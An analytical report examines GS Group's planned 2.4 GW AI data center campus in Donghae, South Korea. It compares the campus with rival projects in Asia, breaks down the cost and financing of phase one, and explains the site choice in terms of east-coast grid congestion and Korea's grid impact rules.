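By the day of the groundbreaking, there were several versions of the claim. The presidential office said the project would "become Asia's largest AI infrastructure facility", a term that could cover almost any building with AI chips. Gangwon Province also called the campus Asia's largest. The report by 장, which follows GS's account, has a more careful version, 단일 기준 아시아 최대, or "largest in Asia on a single basis". The Korean phrase doesn't specify a single what, but "site" is the natural reading.

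Yonhap, whose story The Korea Times carried, quoted the presidential office but called the campus only "one of Asia's largest" in its own text. Reporters often do this when they have not checked a superlative themselves.

The Korea Herald dropped that caution a day later. No (2026) writes in *GS lays first stone of Asia's biggest AI data center campus* that Donghae is "poised to be the largest single complex of its kind in Asia", and quotes Lee calling the center "Asia's largest AI infrastructure" in his speech. The word "single" matches GS's qualifier, so the newspaper was most likely repeating the company's claim. The article compares Donghae only with campuses in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, a 1 GW campus by Google and two by the data center operator AirTrunk that total 1.8 GW. It leaves out China, Malaysia, the Gulf and the rest of South Korea.

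### The rivals

Google and its partner, India's Adani Group, are building an AI hub of about 1 GW around the port city of Visakhapatnam. The state government laid the foundation stone on April 28, 2026, and has raised the land allotment from 480 to 601.4 acres, according to The News Minute's *Andhra govt lays foundation for Google's largest data centre in Visakhapatnam*. Reuters reporters who visited the site found work in full swing by August, according to AsiaOne's *Google's $19b India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* (2026). Activists have gone to court over the city's scarce water and a nearby wildlife sanctuary. In three of the cases they are asking for a halt, which could delay the project.

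Andhra Pradesh's chief minister has named August 15, 2028, India's Independence Day, as the opening date for Google's data center (Aruna, 2026, *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*). A Google executive expected the first phase to be running by the end of 2028 and all phases within five years, according to a summary of his interview (Deshmukh, 2026, *Google、ヴィシャーカーパトナムに1GWのAIハブ*).

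Google may also go well beyond 1 GW. *Google Breaks Ground on $15 Billion Vizag AI Hub*, from the news aggregator Particle, reports a planned increase to 5 GW. This is weak evidence, since the other accounts give no figure above 1 GW, but the site is large enough. Its 601.4 acres are about 2.4 million square meters, nine times the area of the main site in Donghae. At the density GS plans for Bukpyeong, the land could hold more than 6 GW.

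**Reliance in Jamnagar.** Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries planned 3 GW of data centers in Jamnagar, Gujarat. The firmest commitment there is for only 168 MW, which Reliance agreed in June 2026 to build for Meta within two years, with an option to expand, according to The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026).

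In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 would build. The campus's first large project, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster for OpenAI and several partners. The first 200 MW was due in 2026.

In February 2025, South Jeolla Province and Stock Farm Road, an investment firm co-founded by a member of LG's founding family, announced a 3 GW AI data center in Haenam, on South Korea's southwestern coast. Their target date was 2028. SK's data center in Ulsan starts at about 100 MW, and SK has talked of expanding it to 1 GW.

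| Campus | Planned | Under construction | Operating | Expected dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS, Donghae | 2.4 GW | 100 MW with a building permit, or 1.2 GW if all of phase one counts | None | 100 MW in the second quarter of 2028; 1.2 GW by 2029 |
| Google, Visakhapatnam | About 1 GW on three sites | First phase, size unclear | None | First phase in 2028; the rest by about 2031 |
| AirTrunk, Andhra Pradesh | 1.8 GW on two campuses | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
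| Reliance, Jamnagar | 3 GW, in a 2025 press report | Unclear; 168 MW agreed with Meta | Unclear | 168 MW by June 2028 |
| G42, Abu Dhabi | 5 GW | 1 GW (Stargate UAE) | Up to 200 MW, if the first block opened on time | First 200 MW in 2026 |
| Stock Farm Road, Haenam | 3 GW | Apparently none | None | 2028 in the original plan |

Johor and China are harder to include in such a table. Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has gigawatts of planned capacity, but it is split among many operators. YTL's campus in Kulai, one of the better-known ones there, has a planned capacity of 500 MW.

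China's largest concentrations, such as Horinger in Inner Mongolia and Zhangjiakou near Beijing, are also groups of data centers with different owners. China's industry ministry measures capacity in "standard racks" of 2.5 kW, so Donghae's 2.4 GW would equal 960,000 racks. The ministry counted over ten million racks in use nationwide in mid-2025, or more than 25 GW, so one of the country's clusters could well be larger than Donghae. It is much less clear whether any single Chinese campus is larger.

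### Planned, under construction or operating

Donghae's planned capacity is half of Abu Dhabi's. The presidential office did not define "Asia", which in business usually means the Asia-Pacific without the Gulf, though the Gulf states are in Asia. Excluding the Gulf still leaves Haenam and, if Bloomberg's figure is correct, Jamnagar, both at 3 GW.

GS's supporters could also dismiss Haenam because construction there apparently had not started by late November 2026. Donghae is the first gigawatt-scale AI data center project in South Korea to enter construction, according to Telecompaper's *GS begins construction of 1.2 GW AI data centre in South Korea*. This is a good reason to give Haenam's 3 GW less weight, but it also applies to phase two of Donghae, which GS has not started and for which it has not announced a site. If only projects under way are counted, Donghae's capacity is 1.2 GW, not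 2.4 GW.

On that basis, GS has a better case than it does with the full plan, because phase one is slightly larger than both Google's 1 GW hub and Stargate UAE. But the comparison favors GS by counting the whole phase as under construction when the building permit covers only 100 MW. If only that first block is counted, Donghae is about level with Ulsan and behind the 168 MW that Reliance has promised Meta at Jamnagar. The Donghae and Jamnagar blocks are due at almost the same time, so if both companies keep to their schedules, Jamnagar will have more new capacity than Donghae in mid-2028.

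Donghae has no operating capacity, so any working AI data center in Asia is currently larger. The government's and GS's statements are all about the finished campus, but a headline about "Asia's biggest" campus obscures the difference between planned and operating capacity.

### One site or a cluster

GS's qualifier greatly strengthens its claim against Google, whose hub is described as a single campus but will be spread across several sites. *Google's $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) lists three campus locations. *The Looming Energy and Water Burden of India's Data Centres* (Rajshekhar, 2026) places Tarluvada 30 km north of Visakhapatnam, another site on the city's western edge, and Rambilli a further 50 km south. Each site can hold only part of the 1 GW.

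The same rule is a problem for Donghae because the main site in Bukpyeong accounts for only 700 MW of phase one. Phase one is a single 1.2 GW site if the land for the other 500 MW is adjacent, but if that land is across town, the largest single site GS has shown so far is 700 MW. AirTrunk's two campuses average 900 MW, so at least one must be planned at 900 MW or more. The Bukpyeong site alone would therefore not be the largest on the figures in No's own article, even if the comparison covered only Andhra Pradesh and Donghae.

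A looser rule, which counts everything in one area as a cluster, would let GS add up all its land in Donghae, but other places could do the same. Google and AirTrunk together plan 2.8 GW in Andhra Pradesh, already more than Donghae. Reliance is developing another campus near Visakhapatnam, according to The New Indian Express' *AdaniConneX's Vizag data centres to use air cooling, cut freshwater consumption* (2026), and Johor and the Chinese clusters would also be contenders. The claim is strongest under an intermediate rule that counts one developer's buildings in one city as a single campus. That definition is reasonable, but it favors GS, and Abu Dhabi's single 5 GW campus would still be larger.

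### Grid power or IT load

GS AI Infra does not define its megawatts, as Voltgrid News found, and few of its rivals' figures come with a definition either. The uncertainty is large enough to change some rankings. Suppose Donghae's 2.4 GW is the power the whole site takes from the grid. At the draft decree's maximum ratio of 1.5, the computers would get

2.4 GW ÷ 1.5 = 1.6 GW.

This is still well above Google's 1 GW. If AirTrunk's combined 1.8 GW refers to IT load, though, this is less than AirTrunk's total, and Donghae would need a ratio below about 1.33 to stay ahead. Efficient new data centers often achieve that, so GS might keep its lead, but nobody can confirm it from the published figures.

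Donghae would rank above Haenam if Haenam's 3 GW were grid power and Donghae's 2.4 GW were IT load. At the same 1.5 ratio of grid power to IT load, Haenam would have 2 GW for its computers. There is no evidence that the two developers measure capacity in these different ways. Abu Dhabi would rank above Donghae even if its 5 GW were grid power, because about 3.3 GW would reach its computers at that ratio.

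### AI only or general computing

Counting only AI data centers would help Donghae most against Johor and China, where many data centers also run ordinary cloud services, websites and storage. But AI campuses are hard to separate from the rest, because one campus can do both kinds of work. The Pioneer reports, for example, that Meta will use its part of Jamnagar for its core business as well as for AI. South Korea's draft decree has a legal test for what counts as an AI data center, but no such test covers all of Asia.

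GS has named no customers for Donghae. It intends the campus for AI, and the buildings' power density will probably reflect that, but the customers will decide how much of the computing is AI. For now, limiting the comparison to AI data centers excludes some rivals' capacity because of its current use, while all of Donghae's counts because of GS's plans.

GS could defend the narrower claim that phase one is among the largest AI data center projects under construction in Asia, and perhaps the largest if all 1.2 GW counts. Yonhap wrote something close to this. To support a stronger claim, GS would have to publish the IT load, show that the 500 MW and phase two will be built on the same site as the first 700 MW, and still exclude the Gulf from the comparison.

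## What does the campus cost, and who pays?

GS estimates that the facilities for phase one will cost 15 trillion won. Its development company, GS AI Infra, plans to raise about 3 trillion won of that from shareholders and borrow the rest. The widely quoted 120 trillion won figure also includes the computing equipment for both phases, much of which GS's customers would normally buy.

### The three figures

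In one article, 장 reports that the facilities will cost 15 trillion won for phase one and 30 trillion won for both phases, and that GPUs, memory and other equipment could bring the total to as much as 120 trillion won. That is about $80 billion at the exchange rate w.media used in July, or $90 billion at a stronger rate of 1,330 won to the dollar.

| Figure | What it covers | Cost per GW | Status |
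|---|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion won | Facilities for phase one | 12.5 trillion won | Plan in a GS regulatory filing |
| 30 trillion won | Facilities for both phases | 12.5 trillion won | GS's estimate |
| Up to 120 trillion won | Facilities and computing equipment for both phases | 50 trillion won | Forecast |

Subtracting the facilities from the total gives the cost of the equipment alone:

(120 trillion − 30 trillion) ÷ 2.4 GW = 37.5 trillion won per GW.

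None of these figures is a binding commitment to spend. The 15 trillion won comes closest, because GS disclosed the phase one plan to the financial regulator in September, according to *정유·발전 넘어 AI로···GS, 15조 데이터센터 승부수* (김, 2026), though GS can still change the plan. Given that disclosure, Voltgrid News was wrong to treat all the investment figures as press estimates with no filing behind them.

The 30 trillion won figure is exactly double the one for phase one, so GS has probably not priced phase two separately. The 120 trillion won figure is the least certain because it depends on which chips the campus installs and what they cost several years from now.

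According to 유's headline, GS is breaking ground on 120 trillion won of AI infrastructure. The only building with a permit is the first 100 MW block, which would cost about 1.25 trillion won at GS's average cost per megawatt, or 1% of the headline figure.

### Are the figures realistic?

GS's cost for the facilities looks reasonable. It is 12.5 trillion won per GW, or 12.5 billion won per MW, which is easier to compare with smaller projects. The figures below come from *반도체, AI DC 투자 사이클, 건설 경기의 활로* (배, 2026), a report by the brokerage iM Securities; Kim's article on GS E&C; and The Asia Business Daily's *POSCO E&C Signs MOU for Large-Scale AI Data Center in Yeongdo, Busan*.

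| Project | Capacity | Cost | Won per MW | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paju | 50 MW | 320 billion won | 6.4 billion | Building contract |
| Goyang | 20 MW | 150–180 billion won | 7.5–9 billion | Building contract |
| Yongin | 100 MW | 857 billion won | 8.6 billion | Building contract |
| Ansan | 40 MW | About 400 billion won | 10 billion | Building contract |
| Yeongdo, Busan | 80 MW | 1 trillion won | 12.5 billion | Whole project, planned |
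| Donghae, phase one | 1,200 MW | 15 trillion won | 12.5 billion | Facilities, planned |

The figures for the first four projects cover only what the builder receives, which makes Donghae look expensive by comparison. A developer also pays for land, design, the grid connection and interest. 배 estimates that financing makes up 15 to 20% of a developer's costs. The figure for the planned Busan project covers the total cost and matches Donghae's exactly.

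Denser racks also make AI data centers more expensive to build than ordinary ones. 이데일리's *수익률 20%대, 장기 임차수요 수두룩…AI슈퍼사이클 올라탄 큰손들* (2026) puts construction costs at 10 to 15 billion won per MW, excluding GPUs, and GS's figure is in the middle of that range.

The equipment estimate looks low. SK Group plans to build 2 GW of AI data centers in the southeast for 140 trillion won, according to 배. That is 70 trillion won per GW, compared with GS's 50 trillion. At SK's rate, Donghae would cost 168 trillion won, so "up to 120 trillion" may not be a maximum. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data center capacity cost $50 billion to $60 billion, including around $35 billion for Nvidia's products. GS's total is about $33 billion to $38 billion per GW.

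Google's hub in Visakhapatnam is cheaper still, at $15 billion for about 1 GW. But Google designs many of its own AI chips, and its announced budget may not include everything it will eventually install.

The campus's 2.4 GW capacity is not clearly defined and may include power that doesn't reach the computers, which could explain part of the gap. If the computers get only 1.6 GW, the equipment would cost about 56 trillion won per GW of IT load, much closer to Huang's figure.

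The 120 trillion won also appears to cover equipping the buildings only once. Buildings can last for decades, but operators often replace AI chips after about five years, so somebody will probably have to pay for several generations of equipment over the life of the campus.

### Who normally buys the chips?

South Korean data center operators have mostly been landlords. Their main income is rent for space, according to a March 2026 presentation by the accounting firm Samil PwC. The operator provides the power supply, backup generators, batteries and cooling, and the tenant brings the servers, storage and networking equipment.

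If GS follows this model, its tenants will pay for most of the 90 trillion won of equipment. 박 similarly distinguishes 30 trillion won of "direct investment" from a "total investment" of 120 trillion. The claim that GS is investing 120 trillion won in Donghae is therefore misleading.

GS could instead buy the chips, alone or with partners, and rent out computing power. Hyundai Motor Group is doing something similar at Saemangeum, on the west coast. It set up a company to buy about 20,000 GPUs and lease them to Hyundai, Kia and other affiliates, according to *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인* (도, 2026). The company is raising 2.2 trillion won, or about 110 million won per GPU. At that price, 90 trillion won would buy around 820,000 GPUs.

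Renting out computing power can bring in more money than renting out space, but GS would have to risk far more money to do it. The equipment for phase one alone would cost 45 trillion won at GS's rate, three times as much as the facilities.

### How GS plans to pay for phase one

GS AI Infra plans to raise about 20% of the 15 trillion won as equity from shareholders and most of the rest through project finance. In project finance, a company borrows to build one project and repays the lenders from that project's income. The lenders usually have little or no claim on the parent company's other assets. If the project fails, the shareholders lose their money first.

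On these terms, shareholders would put in 3 trillion won and lenders 12 trillion. 김 (2026), in *GS, '15조 AI데이터센터' 투자 시동…5년 만에 회사채 복귀*, estimates that GS Corp, the group's holding company, would contribute about 1.5 trillion won if it held 50 to 51% of GS AI Infra. This is a newspaper's simple arithmetic, and both percentages could change. Other investors would have to supply the remaining 1.5 trillion won or so, and the September reports do not name any.

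Finding the lenders may be harder. South Korean financial companies held 127 trillion won in project finance loans, including loans secured on land, at the end of 2025, according to 배. A 12 trillion won loan would equal more than 9% of that. The total had fallen by 19.5 trillion won in a year, as regulators tightened supervision and lenders dealt with bad property loans. 배 expected little new money to enter the market because building costs and interest rates were rising. The yield on three-year government bonds rose from 2.9% at the start of 2026 to 3.7% in July.

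Data centers are doing better than the rest of this market. 이데일리's *당장 수익보다 향후 가치 투자…데이터센터 PF에 몰리는 돈* (2026) reports that money was pouring into data center project finance by September. GS could also turn to foreign banks and infrastructure funds.

Lenders will want to know who will rent the space, since the rent will repay the loan. If a company with good credit has signed a long lease, lenders can judge the loan largely by that company's ability to pay. Without such a lease, they have to rely on future demand for AI computing in Donghae, and an empty data center there would be hard to sell for any other use.

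A 60 MW AI data center in Gunsan, on the west coast, shows how having a tenant helps a project get financing. Its developers completed their main project financing in October at an interest rate in the low 5% range, according to 이데일리's *60MW에 금리 5% 초반”…한투증권, 군산 데이터센터 본PF 조달 성공* (2026). KT Cloud had already leased the entire building. GS had named no tenants when it broke ground in Donghae, and the first phase of its campus is 20 times as large as the Gunsan project.

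GS could borrow the 12 trillion won block by block. With the same 20% equity, the first block would need a loan of about 1 trillion won. Borrowing this way is the most plausible approach, because a tenant in the first building would make the second easier to finance. But if lenders insist on a tenant for every block, the 2029 date for phase one will depend on how fast GS signs leases as well as how fast it builds.

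### What if the tenants come late?

At an interest rate of 5%, a fully drawn loan of 12 trillion won would cost 600 billion won a year in interest, or 50 billion a month. GS AI Infra would owe this even if no tenant was paying rent. It would also have to pay staff, maintain the equipment and cover the fixed part of its electricity bill. Lenders would probably charge more than 5% if the campus had no tenant, and each extra percentage point would add 120 billion won a year.

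GS has a strong reason not to buy chips until it has customers. If it bought the 45 trillion won of equipment for phase one, that equipment would lose about 9 trillion won a year in value over a five-year life, 15 times the interest on the facilities loan. If the tenants buy the chips instead, GS at least won't own processors that are losing value in an empty hall.

In principle, GS Corp can lose only the equity it puts in. But South Korean lenders often ask the builder to guarantee that it will finish a project on time, and sometimes to take on the debt if it doesn't. GS E&C, the likely builder, could therefore carry risks well beyond the 1.5 trillion won. GS has not published any loan terms, so the size of those risks is unknown.

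Shareholders would probably also have to cover much of any cost overrun. A 10% overrun on phase one would be 1.5 trillion won, as much as GS Corp's whole estimated contribution. Delays would also add interest. As recently as September, GS planned to finish phase one by 2028.

### Can GS afford its share?

GS Corp can probably afford 1.5 trillion won if it pays over several years, but it does not have the cash today. At the end of March it held 371.4 billion won in cash and similar assets, about a quarter of the total. It had borrowed only 150.9 billion won, leaving net cash of 220.5 billion. Its liabilities were just 9.2% of its equity.

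These figures, from the credit rating agency NICE, are for the holding company alone. NICE analyst Ji Hyeong-sam expects steady dividends from subsidiaries to cover GS Corp's running costs and equity investments in new businesses. He also rates its financial flexibility as very good, citing its reputation, its stakes in other companies and the value of its Seoul headquarters, GS Tower.

In September GS Corp was preparing its first public bond sale in about five years, for 100 billion won, with an option to increase the total to 150 billion. 김's article links the sale to Donghae, but says its first purpose was to refinance 80 billion won of bonds maturing in October. Even the maximum would have left only 70 billion won of new money, less than 5% of GS Corp's estimated share. The sale may be more useful for getting investors used to buying GS bonds again.

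The campus also competes with other investments for GS's money. According to *GS, 한솔케미칼에 1533억 더 투자...하반기엔 AI 출자 확대* (전, 2026), GS spent 153.3 billion won on more shares of the materials company Hansol Chemical in the first half of 2026 and planned to invest more equity in AI in the second half.

In August, Heungkuk Securities raised its target price for GS Corp's shares by 40%, mainly because it expected higher profits and valued GS's stakes in other companies more highly. It also praised the group's experience in power and data centers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *GS Focused on AI Business Capabilities, Target Price Raised* (2026). Heungkuk forecast an operating profit of 5.6 trillion won for 2026, up 90% from 2025. That is far more than the 1.5 trillion won, but GS Corp cannot freely spend all of it. Much of the profit depends on oil refining, where earnings swing widely, and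 Chevron owns half of GS Caltex, the group's refiner.

Hana Securities expects phase one to bring GS E&C more than 10 trillion won in orders. If so, around two thirds of facility spending would go to a company in the same group. But GS Corp does not own GS E&C, whose main shareholders are members of the Huh family. An overpriced building contract would benefit GS E&C's shareholders at the expense of those who fund the campus, so GS AI Infra's lenders and outside investors have good reason to check the price.

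### Is there any public money?

No state grant, loan or guarantee for the campus has appeared so far. Gangwon Province has promised in-kind help with permits, water and electricity, but w.media's July report gives no cost for it. The province has reason to be careful with guarantees. In 2022, its reluctance to honor a 205 billion won guarantee for the developer of a Legoland park disrupted the country's bond market.

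Policy lending is the most likely source of state support. The National Growth Fund, a state-backed program for strategic industries, approved 4.3 trillion won for five projects on November 26, two days before the groundbreaking. No GS project was among them. The largest project was Hyundai's GPU company, which will get 216 billion won in equity and 1 trillion won in loans from a government-backed fund, about 55% of the money it is raising.

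GS could apply for similar support, but the loans for phase one alone would equal 40% of the program's 2026 approval target of 30 trillion won. The program could more easily finance a single block, or help a South Korean tenant buy its chips.

It is less clear how much tax relief GS would get. In June the government designated AI data centers a national strategic industry, according to *Pouring 1,000 trillion into the 'heart of AI'* (Han, 2026). The designation does not by itself show what GS can deduct. South Korea has a separate tax credit for investment in certain strategic technologies. In 2025 the credit was 15% for most large companies. At that rate, each trillion won of qualifying investment would save GS 150 billion won in tax. GS has not said how much of the campus, if any, it expects to qualify.

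## Why was Donghae chosen?

장 reports that GS chose the Bukpyeong industrial park for its power supply, transport links and room for large buildings. Power is probably the main reason. Plants on the east coast can generate more electricity than the lines to Seoul can carry, and the government has made it very hard to build a large data center near Seoul. A big electricity user next to those plants would relieve the grid today, but a new transmission line may remove most of the surplus at about the time GS finishes phase one.

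### More power plants than the lines can serve

Five large power stations stand on less than 100 km of coast between Gangneung and Uljin, with Donghae roughly in the middle.

| Power station | Fuel | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Hanul and Shin-Hanul, Uljin | Nuclear | 8.7 GW |
| Samcheok Blue Power | Coal | 2.1 GW |
| Gangneung Anin | Coal | 2.1 GW |
| Samcheok Green Power | Coal | 2.0 GW |
| GS Donghae Electric Power, Donghae | Coal | 1.2 GW |
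| Total | | 16.1 GW |

In 2024 the power lines leading out of the area could carry roughly 11 GW. If every plant ran at full power, the lines would be unable to carry about 5 GW, nearly a third of the total capacity, though the coast itself would use some of that.

The coal plants take almost all of the cuts because the grid operator runs the nuclear reactors first, as their fuel is cheap and their output is awkward to reduce. The 5 GW estimate, which is for a bad day, equals over two thirds of the coast's 7.4 GW of coal capacity. The cuts shrink whenever a reactor stops for refueling. In the spring of 2024, when demand was low, most of the coal units were idle for weeks. Won also attributes cuts at east coast plants, particularly coal plants, to delays in building transmission lines.

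The problem extends beyond the east coast. Na Kyung-won, a People Power Party lawmaker, analyzed seven main lines that carry power to the capital region. They were congested for 5,751 hours in 2024 and 4,864 hours in 2025, or 56% of that year, according to 신 (2026), in *수도권 '전기길' 1년 중 60% 꽉 막혔다···AI 전력수요에 '송전망 대란' 우려*.

### The delayed line to the capital region

KEPCO's solution is two high-voltage direct current (HVDC) links from the east coast, each designed to carry 4 GW. Direct current loses less energy over long distances, but each link needs converter stations at both ends to connect it to the alternating current grid. One link ends in Gapyeong, northeast of Seoul, and the other at the Dongseoul substation in Hanam, on Seoul's eastern edge. KEPCO originally hoped to finish around 2019.

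The route passes 79 villages, and KEPCO met fierce opposition along the way, according to 이데일리. The hardest place was Hanam, which refused permission for the converter station in August 2024 after residents of nearby apartments objected. On November 1, 2026, 서울신문's *동해안~ 수도권 ‘4.6조원 전력길’ 마지막 관문서 막히나* (2026) reported that 15 meetings had still produced no agreement on the 4.6 trillion won project. It also reported fears for the power supply of the giant semiconductor cluster in Yongin, south of Seoul.

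Newspim reported that the climate and energy ministry announced a deal with Hanam residents on November 25, three days before the groundbreaking in Donghae. The deal took 17 rounds of talks, according to *2년째 멈춘 동서울변환소 증설 시동…17차례 협의 끝 합의안 마련* (김, 2026). Residents' representatives accepted that construction could go ahead while safety checks continued.

KEPCO ordered equipment without waiting for Hanam. In June it awarded Taihan Cable & Solution a 146.3 billion won contract for the Dongseoul link, according to 정 (2026), in *대한전선, 1463억원 규모 '동해안-동서울' 송전 사업 수주*. The opening date now probably depends on the converter station. Stations of this size usually take two to three years to build, so if work starts in early 2027, the link could open in 2029 or 2030, close to GS's target for phase one.

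### How officials score a site

The government began testing the grid impact assessment in August 2024, and permanent rules took effect on November 16, 2026. They apply nationwide, although the ministry can leave out some areas depending on grid conditions. The Electronic Times, a South Korean technology newspaper, set out the scoring:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| **Technical** | **55** |
| Spare supply capacity | 25 |
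| Difficulty of securing that capacity | 20 |
| Measures to limit the effect on supply | 10 |
| **Non-technical** | **45** |
| Electricity self-sufficiency | 10 |
| Economic and social benefits | 10 |
| Fit with power policy | 10 |
| Contribution to national policy | 10 |
| Stability of the project | 5 |
| **Adjustments** | |
| Effect on spreading out demand | −15 to +15 |
| Project supported under the special act | +5 |
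| Offer of a site outside the capital region | +5 |
| Density of power use | −5 |
| Choice of connection voltage | −15 |

The project must also pass a separate test of whether the grid can keep its voltage within the proper range.

Since November 16, data centers in the capital region have needed a score of 75 to pass, rather than the usual 70 that still applies elsewhere. The higher mark also applies to developers who had already submitted their assessment but had not received a decision.

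Those five points may matter less than the rest of the scoring. The adjustment for spreading out demand can by itself put two projects 30 points apart. A project that scores nothing on the first two technical criteria can earn at most 55 points from the others, so it needs at least 15 points in bonuses to pass anywhere. In a crowded part of the capital region, where bonuses are hard to get, a developer would probably have failed under the old pass mark too.

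Developers also seem to have been moving out of the capital region before the pass mark changed. During the trial period, they sited 64 data centers with 7 GW of capacity outside the region and 28 with 1.9 GW inside it, so almost 80% of the capacity was outside.

The data center industry objects that the higher mark singles out one sector. On purely electrical grounds the complaint is fair, because a semiconductor plant also runs day and night and puts much the same load per megawatt on a full transmission line. The government can reply that data centers are easier to move, since chipmakers depend on nearby suppliers and thousands of specialized workers. This is a reasonable argument for steering data centers elsewhere, but it concerns industrial policy rather than the grid.

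Applying the new mark to pending applications is harder to defend, because those developers chose their sites and spent money under the old one. In an editorial, the Electronic Times supported the aim of moving demand out of the capital region but criticized the details of the rules. The newspaper called in its headline for officials to judge data centers on technology.

### Easier rules elsewhere

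강 reports that the science ministry's draft decree of November 20 would exempt AI data centers of 50 MW or less outside the capital region from the assessment. Telecompaper's *Korea tightens power grid rules for Seoul data centres, eases regional development* treats the exemption and the higher pass mark as parts of one policy.

The exemption would not help GS directly, because even its first block is 100 MW, but it could help smaller operators that want to set up near the campus. Officials will need a rule against splitting projects, since a developer could otherwise present 1.2 GW as 24 separate data centers of 50 MW each.

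Two other proposals would be more useful for a campus this size. 이데일리's *AI데이터센터 전력평가 '급행열차' 탄다…GW급도 우선 처리* (2026) describes a fast track in which officials would assess large AI data centers first, including gigawatt-scale ones. Developers in designated AI data center zones would also skip the non-technical part of the assessment. This could speed up later blocks in Donghae if the government designates a zone there. Faster assessment would not add grid capacity, so GS would still have to show that the grid can supply those blocks.

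### Regional electricity prices

The government also wants electricity prices to vary by region, but so far the plan gives GS little certainty about what it will pay in Donghae.

The government plans to replace the single national wholesale electricity price with separate prices for the capital region and the rest of the country by the end of 2026, as 신 reports. Critics call this reform a stopgap that would reduce the income of generators outside the capital region while the transmission lines remain full. The two-region split would also be crude, because Donghae would get the same price signal as the far southwest, which has a different problem, a daytime surplus of solar power.

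GS has interests on both sides of this reform. A lower wholesale price outside the capital region would reduce the income per kilowatt-hour of its coal plant in Donghae. The data center would benefit only if KEPCO passed the lower price on through its retail tariff.

A second reform would change that tariff, but only for industrial customers. The design published in August would cut industrial prices in the south by up to 18 won per kilowatt-hour, according to *AI 데이터센터 전용요금제 '감감무소식'…1원 차이에 연 87억6000만원* (서, 2026). Data centers pay the general rate, which rose from 128.47 won in 2021 to 172.99 won at the end of 2025. Donghae is also in the northeast, so even an industrial customer there might not get the full cut.

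The same discount would be valuable to GS or its tenants. If phase one drew an average of 80% of 1.2 GW, it would use about 8.4 TWh a year, and

8.4 billion kWh × 18 won ≈ 151 billion won a year.

The government has promised a separate tariff for AI data centers, but by late September it had published neither a design nor a date for a public hearing. In October the climate and energy minister, Kim Sung-hwan, said the new tariff would not raise anyone else's bills, according to 이데일리. That limits how large a discount the tariff can offer, though a discount for Donghae would be easier to justify than most if it reflected actual savings on transmission.

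### GS's other reasons

The site in Bukpyeong was empty industrial land, so GS avoids slow buyouts of homes and farms. But this only partly explains the choice of Donghae, because the main site will hold just 700 MW of the planned 2.4 GW.

Donghae has an expressway, a direct high-speed train to Seoul and a port. The port may be the most useful of these during construction, because a large transformer can weigh several hundred tonnes and is much easier to bring in by sea than over the Taebaek Mountains. Once the campus is running, transport will matter mainly for staff, spare parts and new servers.

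Through GS Donghae Electric Power, GS Group owns a large coal-fired power station in the same city as the campus, an advantage few other data center developers have. The power company has employees who know the local grid and work with high-voltage equipment. GS also has a financial reason to want more electricity demand on the coast, because the transmission constraint forces its plant, like other coal plants, to cut output. Owning the plant does not entitle GS to send its electricity directly to the campus.

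Donghae's coastal location might allow seawater cooling, but GS has said only that it may look into this. South Korea's many other coastal sites could offer the same advantage.

GS also presents the campus as a way to spread the industry beyond the capital region, 유 reports. The company had little choice but to build outside that region. At a forum in January, Park Jong-bae, an electrical engineering professor at Konkuk University, said new permits around Seoul were almost impossible to get in the short term, according to Digital Today. He suggested building elsewhere for now and returning to the capital region after 2030, once there are more power lines.

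GS's realistic alternatives were therefore other sites outside the capital region. Asia Business Daily's *AI Data Centers Should Be Attracted to Non-Metropolitan Regions with Excess Power* reports that Park named Gangwon, Chungcheong, Honam in the southwest and Yeongnam in the southeast as areas with surplus power. Won notes that Honam produced 32% of the country's renewable electricity in 2025. It would suit a developer whose customers insist on clean power. Donghae has the advantage of power plants that can run at night and in calm weather. GS probably chose Donghae mainly because it already did business there.

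### The drawbacks of Donghae

Donghae's distance from Seoul will add a slight network delay. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so if the cable route is 300 km long, a signal takes about 3 milliseconds to go to Donghae and back. That delay is trivial for training a model or for running a chatbot, which takes far longer to compute its answer. It matters more for financial trading, or for databases that must always keep identical copies in two places.

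Foreign customers may care more about connections abroad. Many of South Korea's undersea cables land around Busan, about 300 km to the south. GS will need several independent fiber routes so that one cut cable does not isolate the campus. Wildfires are a particular risk in this area. In March 2022 a large fire burned across parts of Gangneung and Donghae, and another in nearby Uljin threatened the nuclear plant and its power lines.

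Staffing may be a bigger problem than the network. Many of the engineers and specialist contractors who maintain the country's data centers are based around Seoul. Gangwon has some experience, since Naver and Samsung SDS run data centers in Chuncheon, but that city is across the mountains from Donghae. GS can train local technicians for routine work, but recruiting experienced engineers to such a small city will be harder. Specialists from Seoul would need hours to get there when something fails.

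Donghae can still work for AI computing despite these drawbacks, but it is less suitable for customers who need very fast responses or like to visit their own servers. GS may have to offer those customers lower rent.

### Would the campus relieve the grid?

Electricity used in Donghae does not have to cross the mountains. If the lines are full and the campus draws 1.2 GW, the coal plants can generate roughly 1.2 GW more. The same campus near Seoul would need either that much extra capacity on the lines or more output from plants near the capital.

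How long this helps depends on how much surplus power the coast has. The table below starts with the 16.1 GW of power plants and 11 GW of transmission lines. It leaves out other local demand and assumes each new link adds its full 4 GW.

| Situation | Surplus without the campus | With a 1.2 GW load | With a 2.4 GW load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old lines, all plants running | 5.1 GW | 3.9 GW | 2.7 GW |
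| Old lines, two large reactors out of service | 2.3 GW | 1.1 GW | None |
| One new link, all plants running | 1.1 GW | None | None |
| Both new links, all plants running | None | None | None |

Phase one fits comfortably within the surplus on the old lines. The full 2.4 GW fits when every plant is running, but not when two of the largest reactors are down. If GS's figures cover only IT load, the site could draw up to 3.6 GW at the draft decree's limit, which would be even harder to supply.

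"None" in the table means the campus would use electricity that could otherwise have gone to Seoul, not that there would be a blackout. Gas plants near the capital might have to replace that electricity. Donghae would still be a better location than Seoul, because the power would travel a shorter distance.

Many other users will also need the east coast's spare power. The new links are meant to supply the capital region, including the chip plants in Yongin. AI data centers and semiconductor projects could add demand equal to almost half of the country's current generation, according to a forecast reported by ZDNet Korea. The east coast's 5 GW of spare capacity is small by comparison, and several projects could easily end up depending on the same power plants.

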